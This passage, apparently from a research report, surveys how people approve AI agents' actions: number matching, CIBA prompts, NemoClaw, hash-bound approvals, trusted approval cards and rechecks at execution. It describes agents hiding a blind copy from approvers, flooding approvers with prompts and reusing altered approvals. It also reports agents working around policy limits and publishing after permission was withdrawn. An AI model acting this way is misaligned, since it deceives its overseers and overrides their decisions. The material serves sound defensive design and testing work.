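Many companies responded to attacks like the one on Uber with number matching. The login screen shows a number, and the person must type it into her phone to approve the login. If she didn't start the login, she can't see the number, so she can't approve it with an absent-minded tap. Microsoft began requiring number matching for push approvals in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

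A CIBA binding message can contain a similar code, but under the standard, the person only has to compare what the two devices show. A tired person can skip that comparison, whereas typing the number forces her to find the right screen first.

Number matching works less well for agents than for logins. Someone logging in is looking at the screen with the number, but Dana may be at lunch when Tom's request reaches her. Tom would have to tell her the number, and she would have no reason to find this odd. This might be useful in a small office, since it makes Tom explain what he wants. But an impostor can also phone her, say he is Tom and read out the number, a trick that people fall for with ordinary logins too.

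Matching the number also confirms only that the prompt belongs to a particular request. If Priya has spent an hour working with an agent that has misunderstood her, any harmful request it makes will still come with a valid number.

#### Limiting the prompts themselves

CIBA has an optional defence called a user code, a secret that a person must give the service before it can send her a prompt. The service must ask for the code every time and may not store it. This stops a stranger who knows only Dana's email address from flooding her with prompts. It doesn't suit an agent that works overnight, because nobody is there to enter the code. If Dana types it into the chat, it may stay in the conversation history, where the agent can read it. Fernandez and colleagues suggest exempting services that already have a secure session with the user. An office agent would often qualify, so the code may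 offer little protection here.

The developer of the agent's service could also allow only one open request per action, send no more than a few prompts an hour, and treat a refusal as final until a person starts the task again. The agent should not be able to change these limits.

NemoClaw handles repeated requests somewhat better. A rejected rule stays blocked unless the operator later approves it or allows the connection in the policy. Requests wait in a list instead of buzzing Priya's phone, so they are less likely to wear her down at two in the morning. But the list can be long by the time she looks at it, and she could easily miss one unfamiliar address among thirty software downloads, especially since the terminal lets her approve all pending rules with a capital `A` and one confirmation.

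### Delay, lost mobility and unattended prompts

Both designs make the agent less convenient. How much this matters depends mostly on where the approver is and what she is approving.

| Situation | Approval in a Claude Code channel | NemoClaw's terminal | CIBA phone prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver is out with her phone | She can answer | She needs a remote login to the host | She can answer |
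| Nobody answers | The session waits | The connection stays blocked | The request expires |
| Somebody takes over her chat account | He can approve | He can't approve | He can't approve |
| Somebody picks up her unlocked phone | He can approve | He can't, unless the phone can also log in to the host | It depends on whether the provider asks for a fresh fingerprint or PIN |

NemoClaw's main drawback is that approvals are harder to give away from a desk. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Tool for Monitoring and Controlling a Sandboxed AI* (2026) recommends Telegram for using the agent from a phone, but the operator still has to approve connections in the terminal. Priya could install an SSH app and approve from the supplier's car park. That would put the chat and the means of approval on the same phone again, although a thief would have to get into both apps and past whatever protects the SSH login.

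If she doesn't do this, an agent that needs a new address at six in the evening may have to wait until morning. She could avoid the wait by approving in advance every address she expects the agent to need, but each extra address is another place the agent could send data. This is a small problem for an agent that uses the same few services every day, and NemoClaw is probably a good fit for it.

CIBA still lets people approve requests from wherever they are, but they have to answer quickly. Auth0's five minutes are ample for a shopper at a till, but Dana might be in a meeting. If the request expires, the agent's service has to ask again or give up. An outage at the identity provider would stop new approvals, and if an office keeps a backup way to approve payments, it has to protect that too.

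The agent may not wait for approval. In an OpenID Foundation announcement (2026), Nick Davis, a vice president at Okta, which owns Auth0, says that an agent that reaches a policy boundary today "works around it in increasingly complex ways". Davis has a commercial interest in this claim because Okta sells identity software, but Vuppala's test agent did something similar.

The foundation is drafting a standard for this, the Access Request and Approval Profile, which became an official working group draft in June 2026. If a payment needed a manager's approval, the system would tell the agent so instead of just refusing. The agent would keep a reference to the pending request and could work on something else, overnight if necessary, before resuming the task. The manager could answer through whatever process the company already uses. After the manager approved, the system would check its policy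 again before letting the payment through.

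## Approvals that cover one exact action

A gateway may verify that Dana is the approver and that she is holding her own phone, and still carry out an action she didn't approve. In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) found such mismatches in released agent products, but picked the products for comparison and does not estimate how common the problem is. The usual remedy is action binding, which makes an approval valid for only one exact action.

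A 2018 European regulation already requires approvals of remote payments to cover one exact action, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). The code a customer uses to confirm a payment is tied to one amount and one payee. The customer must see both, and the code becomes invalid if either changes. A thief who intercepts the code for a small payment to a supplier can't use it to pay himself.

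An agent needs a broader rule because it does more than make payments. For example, an email has recipients, blind copies, attachments and body text, and changing any of them could do harm.

### Microsoft's action-bound protocol

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit includes a protocol for approvals that cover one exact action. The project accepted the protocol's specification, ADR 0030, in June 2026. (An ADR, or architecture decision record, documents a design choice.) The protocol depends on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing a single character of the data gives a completely different hash.

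Kodathala and colleagues tested the toolkit's code. By their account, the protocol has these parts:

- The toolkit writes the proposed action in a standard form and hashes it. The hash covers the whole record of the action, so a changed argument or an extra recipient gives a different hash.
- If the rules call for a person's approval, a language model's output can't take its place.
- At execution, the toolkit compares the hash of the action it is about to run with the hash that the person approved. If they differ, it refuses and gives the reason `action_digest_mismatch`.
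- Each approval works once. According to Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the toolkit checks the approval and uses it up in a single step, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend it.
- The protocol fails closed if the toolkit can't validate an approval.

Kodathala and colleagues call this the strongest design by other developers that they tested. The product that uses it still has to show the action to the approver, keep the approval out of the agent's reach and limit the number of requests. In the test, the toolkit accepted 50 pending requests, so by itself it does not prevent prompt flooding. The approver also doesn't sign anything, so an outsider who wants to know what Dana approved has to trust the operator's records.

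### A payment of 20 euros

The approver's signature closes that last gap. Suppose Tom asks the office agent to pay Hartmann Paper 20 euros, and Dana has to approve the payment.

1. The gateway writes the payment in its standard form. Without one, the same payment could have its fields in a different order or contain extra spaces, and each version would have a different hash. RFC 8785, a published standard, sorts the fields and removes the spaces:

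   ```
   {"amount":"20.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"2026-0931","payee":"Hartmann Paper","payee_account":"supplier-0417","tool":"pay_supplier"}
   ```

2. The gateway computes the hash of this line with SHA-256, a standard function. The result has 64 hexadecimal digits. Call it H1.
3. Dana reads the payment on her phone and approves it. The phone signs a short record with her private key:

   ```
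   action hash:  H1
   approver:     dana
   decision:     approve
   expires:      14:15
   nonce:        7c1e90d4
   ```

The nonce can be used only once, as in aiAuthZ.
4. The payment service takes the payment it is about to make, writes it out in the same standard form, and hashes it again. It checks that the hash is H1, the signature is Dana's, the decision is "approve", the time is before 14:15, and the nonce is unused. If every check passes, it marks the nonce as used and makes the payment in one step.

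The table shows what happens to several payments that arrive with Dana's signed record.

| Payment that arrives | Time | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.00 euros to Hartmann Paper | 14:06 | H1 | The service pays |
| 200.00 euros to Hartmann Paper | 14:06 | H2 | It refuses, because H2 is not H1 |
| 20.00 euros to a different account under the same name | 14:06 | H3 | It refuses, because H3 is not H1 |
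| The first payment again | 14:08 | H1 | It refuses, because the nonce is no longer new |
| 20.00 euros to Hartmann Paper, if nobody has sent it before | 14:20 | H1 | It refuses, because the approval has expired |

An intruder can't get the 200-euro payment through by writing H2 into the record, because Dana's signature would no longer match and he can't make a new one without her key.

The hash shows only whether two payments are the same. If the supplier corrects the invoice to 20.50 euros, the service refuses the changed payment, just as it would refuse one for a million, and Dana has to approve again. Repeating the approval is reasonable for a payment, but it would be tiresome with an agent that makes hundreds of small changes a day.

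RFC 8785 does not treat "20" and "20.00" as the same amount, so the gateway needs its own rules for putting amounts, file paths, email addresses and so on into a standard form. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control system for agents, is designed to give equivalent actions the same form whatever software they came from. Microsoft's toolkit has a small flaw in that it writes decimal numbers the way Python does, not as RFC 8785 prescribes. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different hash in a checker written in another language. The mismatch would cause a legitimate action to be refused, which is safer than allowing an unapproved one. The example avoids the problem by storing the amount as text.

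Other designs use similar mechanisms. Slides from UT Austin show an approval with a 15-minute expiry, a single-use nonce and a hash comparison before execution. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's IETF draft that has not been adopted as an internet standard, proposes a signed record that people outside the operator's company could check.

Many toolkits for building agents don't check that the action about to run matches the one the person approved. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight approval mechanisms for this. Three always ran what the person had approved, one did so only partly, and four let something change the action after approval. The OpenAI Agents SDK, one of the first three, ties each approval to the exact arguments and rejects a resumed task if they differ.

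Every route also needs a check that the current action matches the reviewed one, as OpenClaw's developers found with `/approve`. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from the web publishing system TYPO3, describes software that made this check on only one route. If the software failed to save who had approved an action, it could also log a warning and run the action anyway. The developers decided in August that it should fail closed, blocking the action instead.

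### Showing the approver the real action

A passkey doesn't display what it signs, so Dana relies on the text that the page or app shows her. If the agent writes that text, she is approving the agent's description of the action.

Trusted rendering means software outside the agent's control produces the approval card from the same record the gateway hashes. Kodathala's earlier system, aiAuthZ, had no human approval step. He and his colleagues have now built one, ASU (Agent Step-Up), on a gateway that the agent can't reach. The gateway stores the proposed action, sends a card straight to the user's phone and gives the agent only a reference number. After the user approves with a passkey, the gateway runs the stored action and ignores any later version from the agent.

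The card follows rules that make it hard to hide something:

- The title names every recipient, including blind copies.
- Invisible characters appear as visible codes, and the card marks text that it has shortened.
- The agent's names for its arguments appear in a separate section, so the agent can't invent an official-looking label such as "Verified".
- Two different actions never produce the same card.
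- The agent's explanation stays folded away in a box marked as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to the boss. The agent adds a blind copy to a stranger and truthfully describes everything about the email except the blind copy. Because some products now let a model decide instead of a person, they showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the trusted card.

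They also found display problems in existing designs. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a payment to the payee's ID, but its sample card shows a name the merchant chooses, so two payees can look alike. OpenClaw's approval card did well in a code review. It reveals invisible characters, limits length and removes secrets.

In Bernstein's *approval cards*, the hash covers the card itself. If an action can't be undone, the card carries a warning, and nobody can remove it later without changing the hash. This helps with the separate question of what the approver knew at the time.

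### How well the trusted card worked

Kodathala and colleagues tested ASU in three ways. They ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a hostile agent tried one technique at a time against different approval designs. They replayed 609 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark Kodathala had also used for aiAuthZ. Each case paired a user's task with a planted attack. Finally, they gave 23 harmful requests and 11 similar-looking harmless ones to 15 models from nine vendors, and collected 6,120 decisions.

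When an approval covered a whole session instead of a particular action, a hostile agent could always change the action after the approval, reuse the approval or extend it to a new recipient. None of these attacks worked against ASU, which binds each approval to one exact action.

The trusted card mattered most when the agent's description of its action was false. In the AgentDojo tests, the description matched what the user wanted, but the agent requested a different action. The attack succeeded 54 percent of the time when the approver saw the agent's description, and 3 percent of the time when the approver saw the trusted card. The attacks that still succeeded with the card used actions that ASU's policy allowed without approval.

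These figures assume an approver who compares the whole card with the task, which few people would do. For a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, the card made no difference, and attacks still succeeded 54 percent of the time. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5 percent. Putting the agent's summary at the top of the card to make a product friendlier may therefore undo most of the benefit.

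The 15 models caught 30 percent of the harmful requests from the agent's description and 98 percent from the card. They also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests when judging from the card, compared with none from the description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test, because the emails contained placeholder text that the models objected to sending. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2 percent.

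The tests also included cards that showed only a payee and an amount, like a bank's confirmation. With a simulated approver who overlooks some details, attacks succeeded 20 percent of the time with these cards and 6 percent with the full card. A payee and an amount suit a payment, but they leave out the body of an email.

Two results were less favourable to ASU. Using a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over showing the same trusted card on the agent's own machine, but no test let the attacker take over that machine's display, which is the main attack a separate phone protects against. Prompt flooding succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time even with limits on the number of requests.

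The evaluation used simulated approvers instead of people. The researchers chose the approvers' error rates and tested their system against techniques they picked themselves. They also produced a machine-checked proof that ASU runs only what the user approved, but the proof assumes that the user reads the card, that nobody else can enrol a phone in her name and that the page shows the right card.

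### Checking again at the moment of execution

A matching hash shows that the payment has not changed since Dana approved it, but her approval may no longer be valid. If she learns at 14:03 that somebody paid the invoice last week, she may withdraw her approval. Every check in the example would still pass, because the payment's hash is H1, the time is before 14:15 and the nonce is new.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check whether the approval is still valid when the action takes effect. For the payment to Hartmann Paper, the service would check that Dana's approval is still in force and covers this exact payment, that the facts it rested on still hold, that any earlier steps have finished, and that nobody has cancelled the task. The slides from UT Austin give a similar list for an agent that handles a quiz. The agent must confirm that nobody has attempted or published the quiz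 since the review. If anything has changed, it should prepare a new request and "never silently stretch the old approval".

The service has to check the approval and make the payment in one step. If it checks first and pays two seconds later, it will still pay when the approval is withdrawn in between.

All the facts must also belong to the same approval. Suppose Dana approves the first version of a payment order. Tom then corrects the order, and she approves the second version but withdraws that approval an hour later. If the service checks separately whether an approval is in force and whether there is an approval for the current version, both checks pass, although no valid approval covers the current version. Dana's approval of the first version passes one check, and the approval she withdrew passes the other. Santos-Grueiro found this mistake only in cases he constructed himself, so it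 may be rare.

He did find real failures of the other kinds, in 17 security notices for flaws that the vendors have fixed. Thirteen of the notices concern OpenClaw. In 12 cases, the approval did not cover what the product then did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as somebody rewriting the approved script.

#### Whether agents notice a withdrawn approval

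Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice the change and stop, using five models on 18 tasks. The instructions told each model to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The model received no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often models completed the task without authority when the service did not check.

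| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's filter for cyber misuse refused some of the requests.

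The stronger models almost always obeyed a notice, but most of the models seldom used the status tool. A notice can also come too late. In tests with LangChain, a popular toolkit, the owner changed something after the model had requested an action but before the toolkit ran it. The model had no turn in between, so it could not react. LangChain ran all 28 of these actions without valid approval, but none went through when Santos-Grueiro's check was in place.

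He also gave three of the models, GPT, Fable and Sonnet, programming tasks and withdrew their permission to publish to the live system. They published there all 12 times without a check on the approval, and never with one. With the check, they published to a test system instead in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed, so a refusal need not waste an agent's work if the agent has somewhere else to publish it.

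The perfect scores with the check are weak evidence that it works, because the service and the scorer applied the same rule. The results on delay and strictness are more useful. The check added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds. It can also be too strict. When the rule tied an approval to a whole record, a change to a field that nobody had read blocked the action.

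If one company system holds the approvals and another makes the payments, the two can't easily act in a single step. Santos-Grueiro has the approval system issue a short-lived reservation for one exact action, which the payment system uses up. But a ten-second reservation can still be used for up to ten seconds after the approval is withdrawn. A shorter reservation reduces this risk but may expire before a busy payment system can use it.

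### Workflows that ignored a refusal

All these checks depend on the software acting on the decision. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal stops the action and whether an approval leads to it.

Three models first handled 100 retail cases each, such as cancelling an order, once with an approval and once with a refusal. No model carried out a refused action. The models left 7 of the 300 approved cases unfinished, often because they asked for confirmation again. Failing to finish an approved action is annoying, and it can be harmful if the action was to stop something.

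The software around the models lost far more approvals. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed certain paused tasks. It had recorded the approvals but had not put the work back in its queue. Google's toolkit lost one of two approved actions when both approvals arrived together. In a banking test with a third toolkit, Agno, a person approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead all four times.

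Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting apps and AI models into automatic processes. They selected 100 that seemed to have an approval step. In 59 of these, they could compare what happened after "approve" and after "reject". They replaced the outside services with stand-ins so that nothing reached real customers.

The refusal worked in 55 workflows, but in the other four the action went ahead anyway. Three never checked the answer, so they sent a reply to a customer, queued a video for production or published a social media post. The fourth followed its path for refusals, but that path recorded the item as "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

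Action binding alone would not have caught these faults, because the workflows did exactly what the person had seen and refused. The signed record in the payment example therefore includes the decision. A refusal can have a valid signature too, so the payment service has to check the decision as well as the signature.

Four out of 59 is about 7 percent, but the authors chose the workflows for their approval steps and do not present this as the rate among n8n users. The retail cases were also ones they expected to be risky. Operators can run the same test on their own systems in a few minutes by refusing a harmless action and checking that it doesn't happen.

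### How well people judge a command

Finally, the approver has to recognize a harmful action. Alex Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. His own report of the results on scalex.dev, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, covers more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions.

The average player missed about a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7 percent of the obviously destructive commands, but 35 percent of the commands that read things the agent had no legitimate reason to read, such as stored passwords for cloud services. About 35 percent of players caught every threat, though some did so by blocking nearly everything. Another 7 percent approved every prompt.

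Players did worst with `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7 percent of the time. The command looks like routine maintenance, but it runs whatever script the project stores under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The script's text was visible in the agent's history just above the prompt, so most players either did not read it or did not see what it meant.

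An approval tied to this exact command would not have helped. The hash would cover only the text `npm run analyze`, so the script could change without changing the hash. The gateway would have to show the script on the card and include the script's contents in the hash.

Wauters calls the game "just a game and not an academic study", and it differs from real work. About 34 percent of its commands were threats, far more than a programmer would normally see, and players knew to look for them. They also had little time and did not know the project. A real approver has more time and context but is probably less alert, so the rate in real work could be higher or lower. People chose to play, and one person could play many times.

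Players also blocked many harmless commands. For instance, 45 percent refused to let the agent clear out a folder that the next build would recreate. Wauters thinks people who get too many prompts like this stop reading them or turn them off. He cites an internal Anthropic study of 1,053 testers, in which people who had to approve everything missed 86.4 percent of the threats. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code. By the company's own figures, that mode's classifier misses 11 percent of threats.
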